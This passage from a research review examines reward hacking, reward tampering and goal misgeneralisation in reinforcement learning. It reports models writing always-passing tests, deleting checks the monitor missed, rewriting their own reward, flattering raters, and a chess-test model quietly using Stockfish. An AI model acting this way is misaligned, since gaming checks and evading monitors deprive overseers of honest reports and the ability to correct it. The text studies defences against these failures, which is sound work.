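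"Catastrophic Goodhart" proved that if the observed reward is heavy-tailed under the reference policy, some policy has an arbitrarily high average observed reward and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the reference policy. Such a policy behaves like the reference policy nearly all the time and rarely gives an answer with an enormous reward. Suppose that under the reference policy, the probability of a reward above t is 1/t³. Either of the following policies then raises the average reward by at least 10.

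| Reward of the rare answers, at least | Probability under the reference policy | Probability under the new policy | KL | χ² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in a billion | 1% | 0.15 | 100,000 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 10¹⁵ | 0.01% | 0.002 | 10 million |

The more extreme policy behaves almost entirely as before, so its true value is about the same, but its KL penalty is lower and its χ² divergence is higher. If the observed reward has finite variance, a policy can't gain much observed reward without a correspondingly large χ² divergence, so making the policy more extreme doesn't invalidate the guarantee of Laidlaw and colleagues.

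Selecting options above a reward threshold can also fail when errors in the reward are heavy-tailed. Kwa and colleagues considered an agent that picks at random from the options with an observed reward above t, much as a quantilising agent does. If the errors are heavy-tailed and independent of true value, then as t rises, options pass almost entirely because of their errors, and on average they are no better than the options the agent started with. If the errors are light-tailed enough and true value has no upper limit, the average true value of the chosen options rises without limit. Everitt and colleagues avoid the problem by limiting rewards to between 0 and 1 and restricting the number of corrupt states.

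Kwa and colleagues tested which case applies in practice, using two open reward models with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. Each model scored 30,000 random strings of text, and the larger one also scored 16,000 answers from a language model. The rewards looked mostly light-tailed. The researchers also searched for text with an unusually high reward. A model that produced their highest-scoring text 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of about 13 and gain only about 0.02 in average reward. The search covered a tiny fraction of possible text, so more extreme errors could exist.

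A reward with an upper limit, such as a verifier's pass or fail, rules out this kind of failure. It doesn't rule out ordinary reward hacking, and the limit can itself misspecify the reward. For example, if a stock-trading agent's rewards are limited in both directions, it gets no extra reward for gains beyond the upper limit and no extra penalty for losses beyond the lower one.

Light-tailed rewards don't guarantee that a KL penalty will prevent over-optimisation either. Other researchers have observed over-optimisation in language models, even though the reward models that Kwa and colleagues examined appeared light-tailed. Kwa and colleagues think this is probably because the errors are not independent of quality, so the answers a reward model overrates most tend to be worse than average. They conclude that the KL penalty alone can't explain why training on human feedback has worked as well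 as it has.

### Penalising the hacks that a monitor finds

During training, developers can also run a monitor, a program or language model that reads each answer and flags suspected hacks. They can then subtract a penalty from the reward of flagged answers, but this can steer training towards any kinds of hack that the monitor reliably misses.

Suppose an honest attempt succeeds 60% of the time, earning 0.6 on average, while two hacks each earn 1. If the monitor detects only one of the hacks and the penalty is 2, that hack earns −1. The undetected hack still earns 1, so it is the best option.

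Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, produced this effect with Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model. The model had to combine a list of numbers to reach a target, using each number once. It returned its solution and the code that tested the solution, and earned full reward if the two agreed. It could cheat by writing a test that always passed, by deleting the check that each number appears once, or by replacing the puzzle with an easier one. The monitor detected only the tests that always passed.

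Without a penalty, the model cheated in most of its answers by writing such tests. With the penalty, it stopped writing them but deleted the check in about 26% of its answers. The size of the penalty made little difference. A developer who relied on the monitor would have seen no cheating.

### Putting hacks where developers can delete them

Ward and colleagues proposed a different use for the monitor in October 2026. Their method, GRAFT, lets the monitor decide which of the model's parameters learn from an answer, without changing the answer's reward:

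1. The developers freeze the original model and add two small sets of new parameters, called "retain" and "forget".
2. The model answers with both sets switched on, and the monitor checks the answers.
3. An answer that the monitor doesn't flag changes both sets. A flagged answer changes only the forget set, with double strength.
4. At the same time, the model practises with only the retain set on a separate task where it can't cheat.
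5. After training, the developers delete the forget set.

Because flagged answers keep their full reward, the model gains nothing by switching to hacks that the monitor misses. With the forget set in place, up to 38% of the model's answers to the number puzzles contained tests that always passed. With that set deleted, the model cheated in 1.6% of answers, compared with 4.7% before training. The share of puzzles it solved was also 16 to 19 percentage points higher than before training, depending on which of the paper's figures is used. When Ward and colleagues let every answer change both sets and then deleted the forget set, the model still cheated about 22% of the time, so the low cheating rate depended on sorting the answers.

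The undetected hacks never became common in this experiment, probably because the model was already earning its reward from the detected one. In other experiments they appeared during training, but deleting the forget set removed them too. Ward and colleagues suggest that the forget set learns something general about cheating and so absorbs most of what undetected hacks would teach, but they say their evidence is limited.

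They also trained a much smaller model, with 135 million parameters, in six simple environments. In one, the model answered questions such as what colour a banana is, and earned 0.1 extra for each of the words "indeed", "actually", "exactly" and "quite". The monitor missed only "indeed", and a model trained with the penalty learned to say it consistently. GRAFT led to less cheating than the penalty in all six environments, and often still reduced cheating substantially when the monitor caught only a tenth of the hacks it could recognise. In these tests, training on the retain set used the same tasks with a penalty for flagged answers, so GRAFT was partly a mixture of the two approaches.

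GRAFT has its own failures. In an arithmetic environment, swapping which words the monitor could detect left the final model cheating about 60% of the time. In a sorting task, the model could earn reward by either sorting a list or copying it. In one version, it copied every time, so it had no sorted lists to learn from. A penalty does somewhat better there because it makes honest attempts worthwhile. GRAFT also often led to lower task performance than a penalty, perhaps because some useful skills ended up in the forget set.

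The largest test used recorded examples instead of reinforcement learning. Ward and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter model on attempts at programming tasks, half of which contained hacks, and labelled a fifth of the hacks. When a prompt told the model to cheat, it did not cheat on any of 99 new tasks. Given the same prompt, a model trained on perfectly filtered data cheated on about 30%. Without that prompt, models trained with most methods cheated on fewer than about 5% of tasks, so the test could hardly distinguish the methods. Each method had only one training run. In the reinforcement learning tests, the monitors followed simple rules that Ward and colleagues had chosen so that a penalty would fail, so those tests don't show how often penalties fail in ordinary development.

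### Asking for the hack during training

In inoculation prompting, developers change the training prompts to explicitly request the unwanted behaviour, then remove the request when people use the model (Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, *Inoculation Prompting*, 2025). This needs no monitor during training. For example, to prevent a model from learning to write code that only passes the given tests, developers ask for such code in the training prompts. Training then puts less pressure on the model to write it when nobody asks. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) describes this as cutting the link between the faulty part of the reward and the model's behaviour in use.

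Wichers and colleagues tested the method in four settings and found that models learned less of the unwanted behaviour without losing much of the intended skill. Prompts that produced the behaviour more strongly before training reduced this learning more, so developers can compare prompts in advance.

In *Countdown-Code* (2026), which introduced the number puzzles, two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters cheated nearly 100% of the time while the prompt pointed to the loophole, and almost stopped once the prompt no longer did. Ward and colleagues found a weaker effect on the same kind of puzzle, where inoculation reduced cheating but did not eliminate it. Inoculation matched GRAFT when only half of the prompts allowed cheating, which let the model still practise honest solutions on the rest.

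In Anthropic's November 2025 experiments, inoculation reduced the model's other misbehaviour by roughly 75–90%, even though the model still cheated more than 99% of the time, according to Particle.news' *Anthropic Study Ties ‘Reward Hacking’ to Broad Misalignment*. The form of the message seems to matter, since *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) found that training a model on synthetic documents does not stop cheating from leading to other misbehaviour.

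The behaviour may also remain in the model and reappear in other contexts. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) examined versions of GPT-4.1 trained on insecure code with a system prompt that called the model a malicious, evil assistant. Earlier work had found that training with this prompt reduced misbehaviour in standard tests, which left the prompt out. But the models still misbehaved under various other system prompts, including harmless ones. A developer who tests a model trained this way only with ordinary prompts could miss this.

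### Restricting the direction of learning

Developers can also restrict how the model's parameters change. In a preliminary study, *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (May 2026), Deng, Huang and colleagues compared training runs with and without reward hacking. For each of the model's weight matrices, they found the direction that accounted for most of the total change. In a run without hacking, this direction stayed much the same between steps 20 and 80, with an average similarity of about 0.8 (1 means identical). In a run with hacking, the average was about 0.2 lower, and the similarity fell below 0.1 in some layers.

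The method first trains the model briefly on clean examples and records the main directions in which it changes. These are the trusted directions, and during reinforcement learning the method keeps only the part of each update that lies along them. For example, if an update pointed three units east and four units north, and only east were trusted, the model would move three units east. The number of trusted directions, called the rank, determines how freely the model can change.

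Deng and colleagues tested the method on a 3-billion-parameter model with about 24,000 mathematics problems whose prompts contained a loophole. They compared it with ordinary training, sharpness-aware minimisation and gradient regularisation. The last two favour stable solutions, where small changes to the parameters have little effect. *Gradient Regularization Prevents Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* proposes gradient regularisation as an alternative to the KL penalty because rewards tend to be more accurate around such solutions. The table shows the true reward, measured without the loophole.

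| Training method | Peak | After one pass through the problems | After two passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.505 | 0.190 | 0.000 |
| Gradient regularisation | 0.509 | 0.390 | 0.000 |
| Sharpness-aware minimisation | 0.525 | 0.440 | 0.000 |
| One trusted direction | 0.522 | 0.516 | 0.514 |
| Five trusted directions | 0.530 | 0.518 | 0.529 |
| Ten trusted directions | 0.541 | 0.532 | 0.510 |

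With ordinary training, the model was exploiting the loophole heavily within about 50 steps. With five or ten trusted directions, this took about 200 steps, and with one direction it had not happened after 400. Peak performance differed little, so the main benefit of the trusted directions was that performance did not collapse afterwards. Stopping ordinary training at its peak would have worked almost as well, but a developer who sees only the observed reward would not know when to stop.

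The method also needs clean examples to find the trusted directions, much as the check by Opryshko and colleagues needs experience free of hacking. If the clean examples cover too little of the task, the projection will discard useful learning along with the hacks. Deng and colleagues observed this trade-off between using few and many directions. They have not yet tested the method on agents that work over many steps.

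## Whether the three failures belong under one heading

Misspecified rewards, sensory errors and wireheading have different causes, and many defences work against only one of them. Everitt and colleagues nevertheless set out to unify them as a single problem in 2017. Three of them later co-wrote a paper that treated tampering separately.

### What the failures have in common

The first argument for grouping the three failures is that they can all give an agent the same observed reward. Suppose three agents each find a state with a true reward of 0 and an observed reward of 1. For the boat, this state is the lagoon. For the household robot, it is the shower, and for a third agent, it is a room where it has rewired its reward channel. Because the observed rewards are equal, the same learning algorithm will lead each agent to return to its state.

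The corruption function is also the same in all three cases, so the impossibility results hold whatever the cause. Everitt and colleagues say that in a standard corrupt reward MDP "the source of the corruption is unimportant". Some defences don't depend on the source either, including quantilisation and penalties for moving away from a reference policy.

This is useful because developers rarely know which fault an agent will find next. *AI Finds A Way* describes agents that fought battles in StarCraft II and earned reward for damaging enemy units or their shields. Some enemy shields regenerate, so the agents learned to let them recover and damage them again instead of destroying the units. After the researchers fixed this, the agents found a way to break the simulator. The first fault was in the reward function and the second was in the game software.

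One failure may also lead to another. In Anthropic's *Sycophancy to subterfuge*, a few models that had learned milder kinds of gaming went on to rewrite their own reward. A review, *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), calls this result striking but warns that the artificial training conditions may not arise naturally. The experiment shows that gaming and tampering can have a common origin, but not that they usually do.

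Even in the 2017 paper, the strongest positive result depends on what corrupts the reward. The proof that an agent can learn every true reward from decoupled feedback applies to sensory errors, but not to a supervisor who behaves irrationally. The results that cover all three failures are weaker. Some show what no agent can guarantee, and others limit the damage without removing the error.

### Why the repairs differ

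The designs against tampering in the later work by Everitt and colleagues do not correct a misspecified reward, and can make it harder to correct. In the boat race, an agent that judges its plans by its present reward function would have no reason to edit the game's scoring program, but it would still circle in the lagoon. If it also foresaw changes to its reward function, it would have a reason to stop the designers from fixing the scoring.

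You can't always tell what was at fault from the repair, though. The essay *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* suggests that designers could fix the boat race either by adding waypoints to the reward function or by removing the targets from the course. *AI Finds A Way* likewise argues that the boat would probably not have learned to circle if the course had no lagoon, so designers have to consider the reward function and the environment together.

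### Changes over time and larger states

Another objection is that the corruption function is fixed, so it can't represent an agent changing its reward process over time. The usual reply is to include the condition of the reward channel in the state. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) use this idea in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* to argue that a reward function could in principle prohibit all tampering if the state captured the tampering's effects. They therefore call the distinction between tampering and other gaming "somewhat imprecise" and consider the corrupt reward MDP general enough for both.

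But the larger state space weakens the guarantees. If a house has ten rooms and at most one is corrupt, the bound on a quantilising agent's average regret is 0.53. If the robot can also rewire its channel, there are twenty states, and the ten with a rewired channel may all be corrupt. The bound then rises to 0.91, which is close to no guarantee. A majority vote would need readings from more than twenty states, but only twenty exist. The laboratory is no longer always safe either, because the robot might arrive there with its channel already rewired. If each of five parts of the reward process could be intact or altered, the ten rooms would become 320 states, and up to 310 of them could be corrupt.

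Some tampering is also irreversible. A program that encrypts its system after raising its reward can't return to its earlier states, but the quantilisation bound assumes that an agent can get from any state to any other.

The argument by Skalse and colleagues also requires the reward function that prohibits tampering to remain in force. Everitt and colleagues point out that the original function can't penalize an agent once a new function has replaced it. They propose predicting how the world will change while holding the present reward settings fixed. To do this, designers have to know which part of the state contains those settings, and a corrupt reward MDP doesn't specify this.

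### Three cases on the boundary

Some real failures fit more than one category. One comes from early work on learning from human feedback. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, showed people pairs of video clips, each one to two seconds long, and asked which they preferred. They fitted a reward model to the answers, using the formula

P(first clip preferred) = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂))

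where R₁ and R₂ are the total rewards that the model gives to the two clips. If the first total is higher by 2, the formula predicts that people will choose the first clip 88% of the time. The researchers also assumed a 10% chance that a person answers at random.

OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences*, a post about this work, describes a robot hand that seemed to grasp an object but was only between the object and the camera. Allowing for random answers doesn't help, because everyone who watches through that camera is likely to make the same mistake.

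One can call the grasping failure misspecification, since the reward model learned to reward the appearance of a grasp. It is also a sensory error, because the image gave people too little information about depth. It may also be input tampering. Everitt and colleagues count holding a picture in front of a camera as tampering because the image no longer indicates the facts that matter for the task, even though the camera still shows whatever is in front of it. But the designers expected the hand to move within the camera's view, so its position alone did not break any rule. OpenAI added visual cues that made depth easier to judge, which improved the information people received without changing how the reward was learned.

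A program that edits its own tests is another such case. The essay on reinforcement learning agents classifies replacing unit tests with code that always returns "True" as specification gaming. Under Everitt and colleagues' definition, it is tampering if the designers relied on the tests staying as they were. The classification depends on what counts as the reward function. The program has changed the reward function if it consists of the tests, but if it is an instruction to run whatever tests are in a folder, the program has left it intact and exploited a badly written rule. Running a protected copy of the tests solves the problem under either description. If someone has asked the program to update outdated tests, editing them is part of its task.

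Everitt and colleagues mention a similar case in some versions of Super Mario, where a sequence of moves lets a player run arbitrary code from inside the game. A capable agent could use this to set its own score. They list it under tampering, although the agent would only be pressing the buttons the game provides.

A chatbot that flatters its human rater could fit any of three descriptions:

- The rater enjoys the flattery and gives a high score for it, but the designers wanted accurate answers. The reward measures the wrong thing.
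- The rater tries to judge accuracy, but the flattery makes a wrong answer seem right. The rater is then like a faulty sensor.
- Over many conversations, the flattery makes the rater less critical, and the rater's later scores train the reward model. This is tampering with the feedback if the designers were counting on the rater's independence.

A single conversation may not reveal which of the three failures occurred. Designers could ask raters to score accuracy and enjoyment separately, which would help with misspecified rewards. To detect wireheading, they could compare the scores of experienced raters with those of new ones.

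### Which conditions the designers rely on

Everitt and colleagues say that one can't identify tampering with a reward function from an ordinary Markov decision process. In their game with rocks and diamonds, the process lists every arrangement of the board, the moves that lead from one to another, and the reward for each. The same list could describe a game whose rules let players make diamonds more valuable by stepping on a square, and stepping on it would be good play.

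To call the move tampering, someone has to add the facts that the square controls the reward function and that the designers are relying on certain conditions, such as the agent staying off that square and not avoiding the user who corrects the settings.

An experiment in *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined* (Hoang, November 2026) shows how much can depend on stating such conditions. Hoang repeated a chess test by Dean Valentine. The prompt told OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra that it was being evaluated on "your ability to play chess" against a strong opponent. The model could also run Stockfish, a chess engine. It used Stockfish in all 20 runs, won 19 games and drew one, and never disclosed in its final output that it had used the engine.

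Hoang suspected that a model trained to use tools might reasonably count them as part of its ability. A new version of the prompt linked to a definition of "your own ability" as what the model could do through its own knowledge, understanding and reasoning. The model then didn't use the engine in any of five runs, and it lost every game. Hoang next tried 41 shorter versions, three times each, and tested the five most promising in ten new runs.

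| Wording | Runs in which the model used the engine |
|---|---|
| Original prompt | 20 of 20 |
| Link to the full definition | 0 of 5 |
| "Your own reasoning" instead of "your ability" | 1 of 10 |
| Link to "Own reasoning." | 0 of 10 |
| Link to "Your own reasoning." | 0 of 10 |
| Link to "Your own ability means reasoning." | 0 of 10 |
| Link to "Your own knowledge." | 3 of 10 |

The grading rule still gave 1 point for a win and none for a draw or a loss. The new wording therefore changed what the model knew about the designers' intention, but not the reward for using the engine. Winning with the engine is a case of reward corruption if "ability" excludes tools, but not if it includes them.

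Hoang concludes that the test is weaker evidence than it seemed that the model knowingly broke a rule, but concedes that a test of chess ability reasonably implies choosing one's own moves. The experiment covers one model and one task. With only five runs, a model that still used the engine a third of the time would have a 13% chance of not using it in any of them. The full definition is close to an instruction, since it ends with a direction to rely on one's own mind, but the shorter versions worked about as well.

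Brendan Long objected in a comment that needing such precision is itself dangerous. Hoang could try many wordings and see which worked, but someone who relies on an AI for practical work has to know beforehand that it will do what they intend.

### Hackable rewards

Skalse and colleagues define a problem by its effect on how policies compare. Write J₁(π) for the total true reward that policy π can expect and J₂(π) for its total under a proxy. The two reward functions are hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, such that

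J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

In other words, some change of policy raises the proxy reward and lowers the true reward. The paper's example is a robot that cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Each clean room has a true reward of 1. The table compares two proxies that leave out part of the house.

| Rooms cleaned | True reward | Proxy for attic and bedroom | Proxy for attic only |
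|---|---|---|---|
| Attic | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Bedroom and kitchen | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Attic and bedroom | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| All three | 3 | 2 | 1 |

The attic-only proxy is hackable because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms. The two-room proxy is unhackable because it never reverses the true order, but it is still corrupt, since the kitchen's observed reward is 0 instead of 1. The 2017 definition also counts some harmless differences as corruption. If a fault halved every reward, every state with a reward above 0 would be corrupt, but the best policy would stay the same.

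An unhackable proxy can still lead to poor work. A robot with the two-room proxy can earn the maximum proxy reward by cleaning the attic and bedroom without cleaning the kitchen. The proxy also becomes hackable once the robot can act at random. If the robot always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic half the time, its true reward averages 1.5 and its proxy reward 0.5. If it cleans only the attic, both rewards are 1, so the worse policy earns more proxy reward.

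Skalse and colleagues proved that this is generally unavoidable. If an agent can choose any policy, including random ones, two reward functions are unhackable only if they rank all policies the same way or one of them is constant. Other unhackable proxies exist when the set of policies is finite. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) found that the finite-set result needs an extra condition, which excludes sets of policies that differ along only one dimension in how often they take each action in each state.

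By this standard, nearly every practical reward is hackable, whether or not training would ever reach the bad policy. Laidlaw and colleagues use a less strict test, under which reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than a reference policy. If training on the attic-only proxy produces a robot that cleans only the attic, that robot is reward hacking if the reference robot cleans two rooms. If the reference robot cleans nothing, the trained robot is an improvement and so is not reward hacking.

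Neither definition depends on why the rewards differ, and Skalse and colleagues treat tampering as a special case of reward hacking. This supports grouping the three failures as a way to measure harm. But problems that share a mathematical description can need quite different repairs. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* studies agents that have the right reward but plan with a wrong model of the world. For example, a robot might choose a route over a collapsed bridge because its map still shows the bridge. Whenever such a model reverses the order of two policies, one can construct a false reward function that reverses the same two, but fixing the robot's error still requires correcting its map.

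### A wrong goal from a correct reward

Reward corruption also leaves out goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent learns the wrong goal from a correct reward. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that had to visit coloured spheres in the right order. During training, the agent learned to follow an expert that visited them correctly. The researchers then replaced the expert with a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order. The agent followed the new partner and collected more and more negative reward, although it could observe that reward.

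*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes a similar case in a video game where the agent earned reward only for collecting a coin. During training, the coin was always at the end of the level. When researchers moved it, the agent ignored it and ran to the end. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) concludes that training a model to maximize a reward doesn't guarantee that the model will learn to pursue that reward.

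In these cases, the observed reward equals the true reward in every state, so the corruption function changes nothing. The fault arises during learning, so repairing the reward or its sensors would not help, but more varied training can. In another experiment by Shah and colleagues, an agent collected apples for reward and shields for protection against monsters. It trained in episodes of 25 steps, when monsters were nearly always present. In longer tests, it kept collecting shields after it had destroyed the monsters, when it could have been collecting apples. An agent trained in episodes of 100 steps didn't have this problem.

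Developers can often tell the two kinds of failure apart by the observed reward, which is high when an agent exploits a corrupt reward but falls when an agent pursues the wrong goal under a correct one. Further training can correct the second kind of failure, but it usually strengthens the first. Shah and colleagues trained an agent to chop trees, which grew back more slowly when few were left. The agent first cut down almost all of them and its reward collapsed, but because the reward was correct, continued training taught it to leave enough trees standing. This correction can come too late. When the researchers changed the environment so that trees could not grow back once all were gone, the agent still cut them all down and could not recover.

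Wireheading is harder to classify. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* suggests that reward tampering can be seen as a kind of goal misgeneralisation. If doing the task and obtaining the reward signal always go together during training, an agent may learn to pursue the signal instead of the task. It then behaves well until it finds a way to control the signal. In this case, the reward is correct throughout training and becomes corrupt only when the agent acts on the wrong goal.

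An agent might also tamper with its reward because it doesn't want what the reward favours. The essay on reinforcement learning agents gives the example of people with an opioid addiction who take naltrexone, in effect editing their reward function to agree with what they already value. An agent that did the same would be tampering with its reward process, but its observed reward might not rise.
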